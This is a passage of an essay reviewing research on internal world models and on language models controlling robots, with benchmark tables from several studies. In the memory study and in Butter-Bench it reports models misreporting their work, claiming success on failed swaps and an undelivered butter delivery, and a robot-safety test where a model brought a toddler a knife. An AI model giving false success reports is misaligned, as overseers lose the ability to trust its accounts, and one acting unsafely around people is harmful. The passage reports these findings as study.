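Evidence from inside the networks comes closer to supporting the claim. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode a world model, and researchers have found simple versions of such models in networks that never had a body. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network's internal activity recorded which squares each player held. When the researchers altered that record, the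 network predicted moves that fit the altered board.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple form of planning in a Claude model writing rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, it internally represented a possible word for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending. Nobody had designed either network to represent a board or to plan. But both examples are small, and neither experiment tested whether a model would lose its breadth of ability without such structures.

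### What the added parts contribute

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave four language models control of a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base in a two-room home. The prompt and a scratchpad served as working memory. After each task, the model wrote a report and stored it in a database that it could search later. The model acted by calling functions such as "look around", "move to", "grab" and "place".

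One task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a set of shelves. The other was to swap the mug and the cube, which meant putting one of them somewhere else first:

| Model | Shelving success | Swapping success | Attempts at swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 75.5% | 306 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% | 66.2% | 320 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 44.4% | 81 |

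Swapping requires a temporary step away from the goal, which is also what makes the Tower of Hanoi difficult for AICON. All four models could swap at least some of the time without special training. Claude succeeded in all 16 attempts, but its true success rate may be lower than 100%, since a model with a true rate of 80% would still have about a 3% chance of a perfect score.

The test leaves out much of what makes robotics difficult. The simulator gave the model the objects' positions and attached an object to the arm when the arm came close to it. The robot and objects also started in the same places every time.

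Long-term memory had little effect on success. With up to three earlier reports available, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, while Qwen got slightly worse at swapping. The models made fewer function calls on average. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false reports made the memory unreliable. DeepSeek reported success every time, although about 75 of its 306 swaps had failed, so a later attempt could retrieve a failed plan labeled "success". A memory store is only useful if another part of the system can tell whether the task succeeded, which illustrates Newell's argument for studying whole systems.

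Written reasoning has a much clearer effect. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at two settings, one averaging 29 tokens of reasoning before each answer and the other 6,616. The longer reasoning raised its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbolic rules, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Both settings used the same network, so the comparison is close to an ablation of slow, deliberate thinking. Such thinking helps when the steps are difficult, but hardly at all when the model has misread the picture. The benefit also levels off. Gemini 4 Neon did as well with about 800 tokens as with nearly 10,000.

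Some added structure reduces performance. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compares several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting objects when it controlled the arms directly from camera images, compared with 30% for a classical control system. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. The tests used fixed set-ups and come from Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a short list of actions limits a capable model much as a narrow interface between modules limits a car's planner.

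### Language models in control of real robots

The robots in most of these systems pair a language model with a vision-language-action model that moves the arms. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested the language model's part alone by using a small wheeled robot with no arms. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and send messages. Their job was to deliver butter in an office, and Sharrock and colleagues also tested parts of the job separately. Each model tried each task five times. Three people who did not know the building or the tasks controlled the same robot remotely:

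| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |
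| Average | 40% | 37% | 95% |

None of the six models detected that the recipient had gone. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. Even the 60% for route planning was partly luck, because the models kept choosing points on the far side of walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted round the corner.

The test included Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about robots and their surroundings. It averaged 27%, below the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the extra training produced no visible benefit. However, the difference was only four successes, with 30 attempts per model, which could easily be chance, and the robot version may have started from a smaller model.

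One mistake came directly from the model's lack of experience with a body. It tried to drive down stairs until Sharrock and colleagues told it that it was controlling a wheeled robot, and then it began to avoid stairs. One sentence could replace experience in this case, but nobody could list every limit of a more complicated machine.

Newer models are much better at controlling robots. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, completed the tasks that human teams had managed, and did so about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The report adds that language models are still far from solving robotics. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate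 Bridge from a reference image, with very good results after five rounds.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one index. By November 2026, general language models held the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. On the five tests Playground has followed longest, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

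These results reverse the order that Brooks took from evolution, in which movement came first and reasoning was a fairly small addition. The models that could not deliver butter could already write programs and pass exams, and their successors are now learning to move. The results are the clearest sign yet that general knowledge transfers to robot control, but they don't show transfer in the other direction, which the sufficiency claim depends on. Developers disclose little about their training data, so some of the newer models may also have learned from robot recordings.

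General knowledge does not always carry over into safe action. A model that has learned from text that toddlers should not have knives still has to recognise the toddler and the knife. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written tests but often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.
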